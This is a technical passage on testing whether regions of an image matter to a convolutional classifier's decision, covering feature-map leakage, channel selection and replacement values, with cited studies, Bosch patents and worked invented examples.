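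The effective field reduces the leakage at conv5_3, but much remains. Luo and colleagues give a formula for the bell's width when all the weights in a filter are equal. Adapting it to VGG-16, with pooling treated as averaging, gives a standard deviation of about 26 pixels at conv5_3. About 95% of the influence in each direction then comes from a band about 106 pixels wide, rather than the full 196. By this estimate, a cell receives only about 6% of its influence from its own tile, and the 16 cells in the region together receive about 46% from the region's pixels. These figures will differ in a trained network, and the measurements on the street-scene network suggest that training can widen the field. The gradient also measures only the effect of small changes, so it may not predict the effect of removing a whole object.

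### Early, middle and late layers

The location of information becomes less exact with depth, as the same calculation shows for the last layer of each block. The region is again the central 64 by 64 pixels.

| Layer | Cells in the region | Width of the area they can draw on | Outside cells the region can affect | Estimated share of influence from the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 64 × 64 | 68 pixels | 1% | 97% |
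| conv2_2 | 32 × 32 | 76 pixels | 4% | 94% |
| conv3_3 | 16 × 16 | 100 pixels | 15% | 85% |
| conv4_3 | 8 × 8 | 148 pixels | 47% | 70% |
| conv5_3 | 4 × 4 | 244 pixels | 100% | 46% |

Early layers look best on this measure, but overwriting cells in block 1 is nearly the same as covering pixels and creates the same artificial edges. Early channels also respond to simple patterns, so it is hard to alter only the evidence for a person or a crack. At conv5_3, few layers remain that could turn an artificial edge into new features, but the region's information has spread beyond its cells. Layers in blocks 3 and 4 are a compromise between these problems.

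Wang and Lu replaced a cue's cells layer by layer and also measured how much of the total difference between the feature maps with and without the cue lay in those cells. In about 80% to 89% of cases, depending on the network and dataset, the difference spread beyond those cells before the replacement stopped working. Altering the region can therefore still work at layers where information has begun to leave it.

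Replacement typically stopped working in their ResNet-50 at a depth that roughly corresponds to conv4_1 or conv4_2 in VGG-16. The match is only approximate because the two networks have different structures. The depth also varied between images, so a single layer is unlikely to suit all of them. On one dataset, the middle half of the cases had relative depths between 0.57 and 0.75.

Leakage is also a problem in vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them, so receptive-field arithmetic puts no limit on the leakage. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict attributes of one part of a bird from the internal features at another. In the DINOv3 model, features from the wing predicted attributes of the head almost as well as features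 from the head itself, and vice versa.

The colours of a bird's head and wings may be correlated, in which case good predictions from the wrong part would not prove leakage. So Aniraj and colleagues compared these results with those from a two-stage version, in which a second network processes each part separately, without information from the rest of the bird. The wrong part was much less informative in this version, which is good evidence that most of the original effect came from leakage. They tested transformers, but the same control would work for a convolutional network.

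### Carrying a mask through the layers

Another way to deal with leakage is to keep the region's information out of the whole calculation. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) do this with layer masking in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The method removes the region's pixels and carries a mask through the network alongside the image. Before each convolution or pooling step, it fills a narrow strip inside the masked area with averages of the neighbouring unmasked values, which avoids a sharp edge. After each step, it updates the mask to cover only cells whose entire receptive field lies inside the removed region.

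The mask shrinks with depth as a result. For the 64-pixel region in the example network, it would cover 6 by 6 cells at conv3_3 and none from conv4_1 onwards, where every cell has a value but none depends on the removed pixels. By contrast, overwriting 16 cells at conv5_3 leaves the other 180 cells with whatever they had already received from the region.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested layer masking on a ResNet-50 by removing more and more 16-by-16-pixel patches in random order. Averaged over all levels of removal, accuracy was about 58% with layer masking, 24% when grey replaced the patches and 18% when black did. One reason for the difference is that scattered patches look like a maze or a crossword, which are both ImageNet classes.

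They also tested whether the shape of the mask reveals the label. A network may still label an image "sunglasses" when the sunglasses are covered by a black patch of the same shape. They compared masks that followed the object's outline with the same masks cut into four pieces and rearranged. Of the masking methods, layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy when the mask followed the outline and the highest when it was in pieces, so the outline helped the network least with this method. However, for a network trained on images that included grey patches, grey masking did about as well as layer masking or better, on average.

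Layer masking is a good reference for a region test because it shows roughly how the network would respond if the region's pixels were missing. It does not show how the head uses particular units at a given layer, so it cannot replace a test that alters selected channels. If layer masking changes the predicted class but overwriting the region's cells at conv5_3 does not, a likely explanation is that information from the region has leaked into the surrounding cells.

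### A procedure for choosing the layer

The arithmetic gives only an upper limit on leakage, so the tester should measure it in the network under test. One way is to take a second image $y$ with different content and make a composite $x'$, which has the region from the original image $x$ and the surroundings from $y$. If $a_x(i,j)$ is the list of activations at a cell for image $x$, the leakage into the region is

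$$\ell = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in R}\lVert a_x(i,j)-a_{x'}(i,j)\rVert}{\sum_{(i,j)\in R}\lVert a_x(i,j)-a_y(i,j)\rVert}$$

The ratio divides the distance the inside units move when only the outside pixels change by the distance they move when the whole image changes. A value near 0 means the inside units depend almost entirely on the region, and a value near 1 means changing the surroundings affects them about as much as changing the whole image.

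A sharp seam between the two images would itself change the units' activations, so the tester should blend the images gradually, with the transition outside the region. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026), a study of the brain's primary visual cortex, takes a similar precaution when measuring receptive fields. It slides a soft-edged spot, rather than a hard-edged square, over the image and records how much the features change.

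The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the region in pixels, the rounding rule and the layers to test before running anything. For VGG-16, the last layers of blocks 2 to 5 are a reasonable set.
2. Map the region to cells separately for each layer, using the correct centres.
3. Measure $\ell$ at each layer on a few dozen images, with several different surroundings for each.
4. Change only the region's pixels and measure how much of the total change in the feature map falls outside the region's cells.
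5. Run the region test at every chosen layer. Give most weight to the deepest layer at which both kinds of leakage are low, and report the others alongside it.

Deciding how low $\ell$ must be is a matter of judgement. For example, if $\ell$ were 0.1 at conv3_3, 0.3 at conv4_3 and 0.7 at conv5_3, a flip at conv5_3 alone would be weak evidence that the region matters, because the altered units depend heavily on the region's surroundings.

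The values of units can also change without affecting the decision. To check this, the tester can copy the inside units from $x'$ into the feature map of $x$ and run the head. The two images share the same region but have different surroundings, so if the margin hardly changes, the outside information in those cells had little influence on the label, at least for the surroundings tested.

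## Choosing which units to alter

After fixing the region and the layer, the tester chooses which channels to alter. Altering all 512 channels of conv5_3 in the region's cells tests whether anything there matters to the decision, while altering only some tests whether a particular kind of content matters, such as the shape of a person or the texture of a crack.

### All channels or a selection

Altering every channel is the better starting point because the tester doesn't need to know what any channel responds to, but the result is less specific. The pedestrian's cells also carry information about the road and the pavement, and any of this could be why the classification flips. If different channels carry the information about people and paving, the tester can separate their effects by altering only the channels that respond to people, and then only those that respond to paving.

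In the example network, the tester can calculate each channel's effect exactly. Let $c$ be the predicted class and $d$ a rival. Altering channel $k$ in region $R$ reduces the lead of $c$ over $d$ by

$$g_k = \frac{w_{c,k}-w_{d,k}}{196}\sum_{(i,j)\in R}\bigl(a(i,j,k)-b(i,j,k)\bigr)$$

Because the head is linear, the effect of altering several channels is the sum of their $g_k$. The predicted class loses its lead when this sum exceeds the original lead. Some channels have a negative $g_k$ because they add more to the rival's score than to the predicted class's score.

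Suppose the positive values in a region add up to 3.0 and the negative ones to −2.9. Altering all 512 channels lowers the lead by only 0.1, so the region seems irrelevant. Altering only the positive channels lowers it by 3.0, enough to overturn the pedestrian's lead of 2.7. Both results are correct, since the region contains strong evidence for and against the label. However, a tester could cause a flip in almost any region by altering only the channels that favour the label. Such a flip means little unless the same selection method rarely causes flips in control regions.

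### Activation strength and gradients

The simplest method is to select the channels with the highest average activation in the region. Some channels are highly active in nearly every image, so it helps to divide each channel's activation by its own average over many images. The ranking then shows which channels respond unusually strongly to something in the region, but not what they respond to or whether the head uses them.

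People usually work out what a channel responds to by looking at the images that activate it most. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how well this works for learned features in two vision transformers. They showed an AI model the images that activated a feature most, with the active areas marked, and asked which of two new images would activate the feature more. They made the task deliberately difficult by choosing pairs that were similar overall but activated the feature very differently. For one of the transformers, on a dataset of birds, the model was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding images with low activation raised this to 73.0%. Before labelling a channel "person" or "crack", a tester should therefore also look at images that hardly activate it.

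Multiplying a unit's activation $a$ by the gradient of the margin estimates how far the margin would fall if the unit were set to zero. For any other replacement value $b$, the tester multiplies the gradient by $a-b$. In the example network, this gives $g_k$ exactly, provided the strongest rival stays the same.

The estimate can be badly wrong with the original VGG-16 head, because its pooling step keeps only the largest of four neighbouring activations. The gradient therefore assigns the whole effect to that one unit. But if the tester sets that unit to zero, the second-largest activation takes its place, and the score may barely change.

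The tester also has to combine the values from different cells. Gu and colleagues add up absolute values so that positive and negative effects don't cancel out. This works well for finding every influential feature, but a tester who wants to know which features support the label should keep the signs.

### Matching channels to concepts and annotations

Network dissection labels channels by comparing them with images in which people have outlined objects, parts and materials. Its score, intersection over union, is the area where the channel is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. If a channel is active on 30 cells, a person in the image covers 40, and 20 cells belong to both, the score is 20/50, or 0.4. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) describe this score in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and calculated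 it for 1,198 concepts.

The tester can then alter every channel whose best match is "person". This selection depends on content, not on the decision, so it avoids the trick described above. But it needs outlined examples, which a factory would probably have to make for its own defects.

Bosch's patent on identifying filters, granted in the United States in November 2023 as US 11,810,341, instead starts from an annotation of the part of the image that should matter. Each filter produces one channel, so choosing filters amounts to choosing channels. The version with a greedy search, which takes the best available option at each step, works as follows:

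1. Start with an empty set of channels.
2. For each channel outside the set, combine its output with those of the channels already in the set, and enlarge the result to the size of the image. This gives one candidate heatmap per channel.
3. Score each heatmap by how well it matches the annotation, for example by intersection over union.
4. Add the channel with the best score to the set, and repeat from step 2 until the score reaches a chosen threshold.

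If no remaining channel improves the score, the search can continue in the preceding layer. A version that needs less computation tries the channels in order of their gradients and drops any that makes the match worse.

An invented example shows how the search works. A crack covers ten cells, numbered 1 to 10, and the threshold is 0.8. For simplicity, the heatmap consists of all cells where at least one chosen channel is active, and no two channels are active on the same cell outside the crack.

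| Channel | Active cells on the crack | Active cells elsewhere | Score alone | Score together with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 | 1 | 6/11 = 0.55 | |
| B | 7 to 9 | 0 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| C | 1 to 5 | 0 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 6/11 = 0.55 |
| D | 6 to 10 | 5 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 10/16 = 0.63 |

The search picks A first, then B, and stops at 0.82.

This score depends only on where the channels are active, but their effect on the decision also depends on the head's weights. If channel A has the same weight for "OK" and "not OK", its $g_k$ is zero, and altering it leaves the margin unchanged however well it matches the crack. Trying channels in order of their gradients doesn't solve this, because the match still determines which ones stay in the set.

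Bosch's patent accounts for the problem with an optional last step, which flags any channel in the final set whose gradient falls below a threshold. The reason is that such a channel may have learned something useful that hardly affects the classification. This is useful to know for an inspection system, where the network might detect a crack but barely use it to classify the part.

The search leaves out channel C because it covers nearly the same cells as A and adds nothing to the score. That is reasonable if the aim is a small set that reproduces the annotation, but in a removal test, C may still carry enough evidence of the crack to preserve the label after the tester alters A and B. The tester should therefore add to the set any channels that overlap heavily with the chosen ones.

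The search is also unlikely to find a shortcut, because a channel that responds to the part holder makes the match worse. The method is suited to testing whether the network uses what the annotator marked, but not to finding what else the network uses. The patent gives no test results.

### What happened when researchers switched channels off

In 2018 researchers disagreed about how much individual channels mattered. Earlier work had found that a channel's preference for one class was a poor guide to its importance for overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues agreed, but showed that a channel can have large effects on particular classes that don't show up in overall accuracy. They switched off one channel at a time, over the whole image, in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which had been trained to recognise 365 kinds of place.

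One channel in the last convolutional layer responded to beds. Switching it off lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points (about 46 of that class's 200 test images) and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half the channels in that layer, switching off the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. These figures are somewhat exaggerated because they come from the worst-affected of 365 classes. Still, the affected classes matched what the channels responded to. Switching off a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs.

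Zhou and colleagues then switched off groups of channels, adding at each step the channel whose loss most reduced the accuracy of a given class. Switching off five channels lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and switching off ten lowered it by more than 40. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels made almost no difference. They appear to have chosen the channels and measured the damage on the same images, which would exaggerate the effect of the chosen groups, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

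In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) switched off pairs of units in a very small network for handwritten digits, with 20 units in the first hidden layer and no convolutions. Switching off two units together did more damage than the combined damage from switching off each alone. With one pair switched off, the network mislabelled more than half the images of one digit that it had labelled correctly with either unit switched off alone. Meyes and colleagues conclude that some units carry the same information, so one can make up for the loss of the other.

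The same pattern can arise when effects on the scores simply add up. If the margin is 2.7 and two channels each contribute 1.5, altering either one leaves a margin of 1.2, but altering both lowers it to −0.3, which flips the label. Whichever explanation is right for the digit network, testing one unit at a time would have missed the dependence.

Meyes and colleagues also tested VGG-19, which is closely related to the example network. In one of its later layers, switching off 25% of the channels did little more damage than switching off 10%. They suggest that other channels or layers hold the same information.

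Diviš and Hrúz (2021), in *Neural Criticality*, had automotive safety in mind. Safety engineers look for single points of failure, which are components whose fault alone can make a system fail. Neuron criticality analysis applies this idea to a network by setting the weights of one filter at a time to zero. If $p_c$ is the network's confidence in the correct class and a prime marks values after the alteration, the filter's criticality for an image is

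$$\text{criticality}=\begin{cases}p_c-p'_c & \text{if the label stays the same}\\ 1/(1-p'_d) & \text{if it changes to } d \text{ and } p'_d<0.5\\ 2 & \text{if it changes to } d \text{ and } p'_d\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

Values above 1 therefore mean a flip. The user can also set a threshold below which a loss of confidence counts as zero.

Diviš and Hrúz analysed four networks with 150 images of street signs and 150 of mountain bikes. The networks had originally classified all of these images with more than 80% confidence. VGG-16 had the lowest criticality. In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which are designed to need less computation, switching off a single filter could change the predicted class. The most critical filters were mainly in early layers that compress the feature map into few channels.

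Given these results, the absence of a flip after altering one channel in VGG-16 is very weak evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on the region. In a compact network, a flip may mean only that the tester has disrupted a channel that almost everything later depends on, whatever was in the region. The evidence covers just two classes. Diviš and Hrúz also switched filters off over the whole image, so the risk of a misleading flip could be smaller when only a few cells are altered.

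### How redundant channels hide a dependence

Suppose 30 channels respond to the pedestrian, and each contributes 0.15 to the margin of 2.7. Altering one leaves a margin of 2.55, and altering ten leaves 1.2. The classification flips only when 19 are altered. A tester who altered ten and recorded only flips would wrongly conclude that the pedestrian doesn't matter.

Recording the margin helps, because the drop from 2.7 to 1.2 is already a sign of dependence. It doesn't always help, however. In a head with several layers, one channel may fully compensate for another, so the margin stays the same until the tester has altered both. Only altering more channels can then reveal the dependence. (Another region may also support the label, and altering more channels in this one doesn't address that.)

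### Newer ways to find what matters

*Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) describes a way to see what a channel represents. The researchers used ResNet-50, whose second-to-last layer has 2,048 values, each the average of one channel over all cells. They trained a linear model to translate these values into the input of an image generator. They could then raise or lower one value and see how the generated picture changed, for instance that a dog's snout grew longer.

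They also ran each new picture through the classifier and counted a value as relevant to a class if it shifted the class's probability by more than 0.15 on average. Some values were relevant to several dog breeds, but no single value was relevant to the Border Collie, which again suggests a class can depend on many channels at once.

The method could provide a shortlist of channels to alter within a region. But Wehrheim and colleagues altered channels across the whole image and used only generated images. The generator may also change several things at once, so a shift in probability may not come from the feature a viewer notices.

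Altering individual channels is not always the right choice, because a channel may respond to several unrelated patterns and many channels may be involved in the same pattern. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network meant to address both problems. It describes the activations at one cell as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, then rebuilds the activations from those features. Each feature corresponds to a fixed pattern across the channels, so altering one feature changes many channels together.

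Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied this to two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, in which image patches play the role of cells. The rebuilt activations are never quite the same as the originals, and the difference alone could affect the output. Stevens and colleagues therefore add the reconstruction error back after the edit. If $x$ is the list of activations at a patch, $f$ and $f'$ are the feature values before and after the edit, and $W$ contains the pattern for each feature, the result is

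$$x' = x + W(f'-f)$$

An edit that changes no feature leaves $x$ exactly as it was.

In one example, reducing a feature for blue feathers changed the label of a photograph from "blue jay" to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. In another, suppressing a feature for sand made DINOv2 label a beach as earth and water, while the rest of the scene hardly changed. Their software lets users edit features at chosen patches, although in the sand example they suppressed the feature everywhere. These are mostly individual examples, so they don't show how often such edits work. Gu and colleagues also tested only transformers. They limit each edit to the smallest group of patches that contains at least 80% of the feature's activation.

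Sparse autoencoders can also be trained on convolutional networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes training them on activations from ten grid positions in each image. The experiment closest to a region test is in Sharma's *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used a ConvNeXt-Tiny that recognises 70 families of aircraft. The network's last feature map has 7 by 7 cells and 768 channels. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features, picked eight that seemed to respond to parts such as landing gear and cabin windows, and took the 50 image patches that activated each of the eight most.

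| Alteration | Average drop in margin | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the feature at its most active cell | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature at all 49 cells | 0.113 | 0% |
| Blur the image at that cell | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur the surrounding 3 by 3 cells | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 by 3 block | 1.106 | 4.5% |

The regions clearly matter, but no single feature in them determines the label. Sharma attributes this to the evidence being spread over several features and places, which fits the older results on channels. However, the comparison is uneven because blurring a block affects everything in it, while the other edits change one feature out of thousands. Altering all 768 channels in the same nine cells would have been fairer, but Sharma didn't try it. He also chose and tested the eight features on the same images.

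### Rules for selecting and testing a set

The tester should select channels on one set of images and run the test on another because, as in a search for influential regions, some of the 512 channels will seem important by luck. Frames from the same drive, or images of parts from the same production batch, should stay in the same set because they are too similar to count as independent. Bosch's patent describes a useful selection method, which is to run the search on many annotated images and keep the channels it picks most often.

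The tester also needs to compare the selected channels with random ones that are similarly active in the region. Sharma's controls show why the activations should be similar. He suppressed random features with almost no effect, but nearly all features in a sparse autoencoder are close to zero at any given cell, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. A fair control changes the feature map about as much as the selected set does. If the selected set lowers the margin more than each of 100 such random sets, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1%.

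Finally, the tester should enlarge the set until the result settles, keeping the order of the channels from the selection images. Invented results for the pedestrian might look like this:

| Channels altered | Margin with selected channels | Average margin with random channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 40 | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| 80 | −0.6 | 2.0 |

Stopping at 20 channels would have missed the flip. The margin hardly changes between 40 and 80, so the first 40 channels account for most of the effect. As the set grows, random channels with similar activations become harder to find, and none are left once the set contains all 512. The comparison then has to come from a control region.

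## Choosing the replacement values

After choosing the cells and channels, the tester needs a new value for each selected unit. The main difficulty is that unusual values can cause a flip even if the region doesn't matter. The head learned its weights from the feature maps of real images, and training doesn't determine how it responds to other kinds of feature maps.

Even in the simple example network, the result can depend on the choice. Suppose the units in the pedestrian's 4 by 7 cells contribute 3.0 to the lead of "pedestrian" over "cyclist", and everything else contributes −0.3, which gives the original lead of 2.7. The lead after overwriting all 512 channels is then

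$$m' = -0.3 + C(b), \qquad C(b)=\frac{1}{196}\sum_{(i,j)\in R}\sum_k (w_{c,k}-w_{d,k})\,b(i,j,k)$$

where $c$ is "pedestrian" and $d$ is "cyclist". The class flips whenever the replacement values contribute less than 0.3. With invented contributions, and with "cyclist" always the strongest rival, the results might be:

| Replacement | Contribution $C(b)$ | New lead | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.3 | Yes |
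| Channel mean | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Noise around the mean | 0.5 on average | 0.2 on average | Rarely |
| Cells from an image of an empty road | 0.4 | 0.1 | No |
| Cells from an image of a cyclist | −1.5 | −1.8 | Yes |
| Values optimised to cause a flip | −3.0 | −3.3 | Yes |

The meaning of a flip therefore depends on the values that replaced the region. With this head, unusual values can only shift the channel averages. Their effects are harder to predict with the original VGG-16 head, because its fully connected layers can respond strongly to unfamiliar combinations. Altering an earlier layer, such as conv3_3, also introduces artificial edges.

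### Flips caused by the replacement itself

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this problem for pixels in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They removed more and more patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs, painting them black for a ResNet-50. For a small vision transformer, they could leave the patches out of the calculation, so they needed no replacement values.

The ResNet-50 soon changed its labels, even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new labels were mostly unrelated to the photograph. The transformer kept its original label for much longer, and when the label did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Jain and colleagues call the distortion in the ResNet "missingness bias".

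LIME, a widely used explanation method, ranks the parts of an image by switching them on and off. In another experiment, which closely resembles a removal test, Jain and colleagues covered the highest-ranked parts and recorded how often the label flipped. They compared the network's own ranking with one from a copy of the network trained from a different random start, one from the transformer, and a random one. The ResNet-50's label flipped at about the same rate with all four rankings, so the flips were almost no evidence of which parts mattered. The transformer's label flipped fastest with its own ranking and rarely with the random one.

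The choice of colour also affected the explanations. Jain and colleagues repeated the LIME analysis with eight replacement colours, and for the ResNet-50 the resulting rankings agreed little more than random rankings would. They altered pixels in scattered patches, so the bias may be smaller when one compact region is altered at conv5_3. But that alteration can also produce an input unlike any in training, which is the cause of the bias.

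Training on altered images can reduce the bias. When Jain and colleagues removed a random half of the patches from the training images, the retrained ResNet-50 kept its labels for longer as patches were removed in testing. A company that plans to use region tests could include such alterations in training from the start. Retraining a copy only for the test is less useful, because the result applies to the copy and not to the network in the vehicle or on the production line.

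### Zero and the channel mean

Setting units to zero tests whether the decision survives without any activation in the region. A rectified channel is zero wherever the input does not match its filter, so individual zeros are normal. It is unusual for all 512 channels to be zero across 28 neighbouring cells, because even plain road or bare metal usually activates some of them.

Zeros can also favour a class for reasons unrelated to the region. Each score in the example network includes a constant $\beta_c$, which stays the same when activations are set to zero. If "OK" has a high constant and "not OK" depends on strong activations, zeroing activations anywhere moves the decision towards "OK". The decision on a defective part could then flip to "OK" because of a general loss of activation.

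The patent *Method for determining explainability mask by neural network, system and medium* (2022) uses zeros as replacement values while searching for an influential region. The search can start from the unaltered feature map or from one with all activations blocked. It then adjusts a mask, balancing the amount of alteration against the class score, and can stop when the score crosses a classification threshold. If the score doesn't reach it, the search can extend to the preceding layer. When the search starts with everything blocked, the head first receives a map that no photograph would produce, so the resulting mask may partly reflect the head's response to blank input.

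Using the channel mean instead tests whether the decision would change if the region had average content. The tester can average a channel over all cells and images, or over images separately at each position. Separate averages are better when the layout is predictable, as in road images, where the top is usually sky and the bottom is usually road. On a production line with a fixed camera, they represent what a typical part looks like at each position.

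An average can still be unrealistic. If a channel has the value 0 in nine images out of ten and 10 in the tenth, its mean is 1, a value it may never take. The average also depends on the mix of images. If 99% of them show good parts, replacing a defect's values with the mean comes close to replacing the defect with a good surface. The test then compares the defect with good parts rather than with neutral content, which is useful if the tester intends it.

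### The least damaging constant

Zero and the mean are both constants, meaning that they are the same whichever image is under test. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose choosing the constant that does the least harm:

$$b^* = \arg\min_b\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f_b(X),Y)\bigr]$$

Here $f_b$ is the network with the chosen component fixed at $b$, $L$ is the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and the average is over images $X$ with correct labels $Y$.

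No constant carries information about the particular image, so every constant removes the same information. A badly chosen constant also disrupts the rest of the calculation, so the tester uses the least harmful one to keep this extra damage as low as a constant allows. Li and Janson report that the method finds smaller groups of components that reproduce a model's behaviour, and with lower loss, than earlier replacement methods do.

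In the example network, replacing a fixed set of cells with constants adds the same amount to a class's score for every image. Finding $b^*$ therefore means finding the best fixed additions that the head's weights allow. If most images show good parts, the best additions will probably favour "OK", because that is the safest guess when information is missing. Giving both classes equal weight in the average avoids this. Even then, $b^*$ is the best value on average and may be a poor choice for an individual image. It must also be recalculated for each layer and set of units.

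### Noise with the usual mean and variance

Noise prevents the head from receiving the same artificial pattern each time. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, replace activations gradually with random values that have the usual mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each unit:

$$a' = \lambda a + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)$$

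With $\lambda=1$, the original activation passes through unchanged. With $\lambda=0$, only noise remains. The method then looks for the values of $\lambda$ that let through as little information as possible while preserving the classification. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$$

where the first term penalises a loss of confidence in the chosen class, the second penalises the information that gets through, and $\gamma$ balances them.

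Schulz and colleagues estimate the information by comparing the distribution of $a'$ for this image with that of pure noise. If $\tilde a=(a-\mu)/\sigma$, the standard formula for two normal distributions gives, for one unit,

$$I=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[-\ln(1-\lambda)+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2\tilde a^2-1}{2}\right]\text{ bits}$$

An activation two standard deviations above its mean transmits about 1.2 bits when mixed half and half with noise, and none when noise replaces it entirely. Summing the bits across channels at each cell gives a heatmap in bits.

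For one image, the search starts with $\lambda$ at about 0.993 everywhere, so the network behaves almost normally. It then takes ten steps, each using ten copies of the image with different noise. It also smooths $\lambda$ across neighbouring cells, because otherwise the result follows the grid pattern left by pooling and filters that skip positions. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the resulting heatmaps did better than ten alternatives in five of six comparisons.

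If the method assigns a region zero bits, the network can reach its decision without information from that region's cells. Most heatmaps don't provide this guarantee. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights the railway tracks in a picture of a locomotive. With other heatmap methods, this result doesn't guarantee that the network ignores the locomotive. A score of zero bits would show that the locomotive's cells are unnecessary, but Schulz and colleagues point out that the network might still use them when there is no noise.

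A region test requires no search. The tester sets $\lambda$ to 0 in the region and 1 elsewhere, repeats the test with perhaps 100 sets of random values, and reports the share of runs in which the predicted class flips. In the example network, this gives almost the same result as using the mean, because the noise averages out. If every unit has a standard deviation of 1 and the weights for the two classes differ by 0.1, the noise in the 14,336 altered units changes the lead by about 0.06 in a typical run. Noise can have a much larger effect on a head with several layers.

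Normally distributed noise has two flaws as a replacement for real activations. It includes negative values, which a rectified layer never produces, so the tester should add the noise before rectification or draw from stored activations instead. It also varies independently in each unit, whereas channels that respond to heads and legs are often active together.

### Values from another image

Activations from a contrast image keep such connections within the region, because a real photograph produced them. Substituting them tests whether the decision would change if the region contained what the contrast image contains.

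The contrast image also adds evidence for the class it shows. In the invented example, the cyclist's cells contribute −1.5, so an ordinary photograph can produce half of the shift from −0.3 to −3.3 that an optimiser achieves. A flip to "cyclist" may therefore come from adding a cyclist rather than removing the pedestrian. Cells showing an empty road are better for testing removal. They should also match the surroundings, because half a parked car beside an unaltered stretch of pavement is not a normal scene either.

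One contrast image can be unrepresentative, so the tester should use several and report how the results vary. *DiffCAM* (2025) introduces a heatmap method that similarly measures the importance of features by how an image differs from a group of reference images. These differences depend on the group chosen. If the image shows a pedestrian in a city and the reference group shows motorways, the differences include the pavement and the buildings. A group of city streets without pedestrians isolates the person much better.

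### Bosch's algorithm for contrast images

The Bosch patent on overwriting feature maps turns this kind of replacement into a complete procedure for finding influential regions. According to the Chinese claims of Munoz Delgado, it works as follows:

1. The classifier processes image $x$ up to a chosen convolutional layer, giving the feature map $f(x)$. This can be the layer whose output goes directly to the part that assigns the classes.
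2. The method selects contrast images, which are images that the classifier assigns to another class in preference to the target class. It compares their feature maps with $f(x)$ and takes the nearest one as the replacement, $P(x)$.
3. It creates binary masks $m$ on the same grid, with 1 for cells to keep and 0 for cells to replace.
4. For each mask, it forms a variant of the feature map.
5. The rest of the network calculates the target class's score for each variant.
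6. The method adds up the masks, giving each a weight equal to its score.
7. It enlarges the result to the size of the image.

The distance in step 2 is the cosine distance between two feature maps, each written as one long list of numbers:

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It compares the pattern of activations and ignores their overall strength. Written out from the wording of the claims, the variant in step 4 and the map in step 6 are

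$$x'=m\odot f(x)+(1-m)\odot P(x), \qquad S=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}s_c(x'_n)\,m_n$$

where $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell, $N$ is the number of masks, $s_c$ is the target class's score and $\mathbb{E}[m]$ is the average share of masks that keep a cell.

A grid of four cells is enough to illustrate the sum. Suppose a crack lies in cell 2, and the score for "not OK" is 0.9 when a mask keeps that cell and 0.1 when it doesn't. Six different masks keep exactly two cells:

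| Cells kept | Score for "not OK" |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.9 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.1 |

For cell 2, the scores add up to 2.7, and dividing by 6 × 0.5 = 3 gives 0.9. For each of the other cells, the sum is 1.1 and the result is 0.37. Each value is the average score of the masks that keep the cell, so an irrelevant cell doesn't receive zero, and only the differences between cells are informative.

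A high value means that keeping a cell helps preserve the class, so this is an averaged keep-only test. In a related application, *Determination of the decision-relevant image components for an image classifier*, Munoz Delgado instead scores a mask by how much the class score changes when the pixels it marks as relevant change, which corresponds to the removal test. A tester who has already chosen the region can use a single mask for it instead of random masks.

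Taking the nearest contrast image makes a mismatch with the surroundings less likely, but it can cause a safety-relevant error. The claims define a contrast image by the class the network assigns, not by its correct label. If the network missed a pedestrian in one frame and labelled it "empty road", that frame may well be the nearest contrast image to another frame from the same drive, and the method would replace one pedestrian with another. The tester should therefore accept a contrast image only if its correct label is also the other class, and should check what its region contains.

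Other claims of the patent allow the replacement values to come from an average of several contrast images, or from a contrast image selected at random for each mask. Both options make the result depend less on one photograph, although averaging brings back the unrealistic values described above. Enlarging the map also relies on each cell describing its own tile of the image, which is only partly true at conv5_3.

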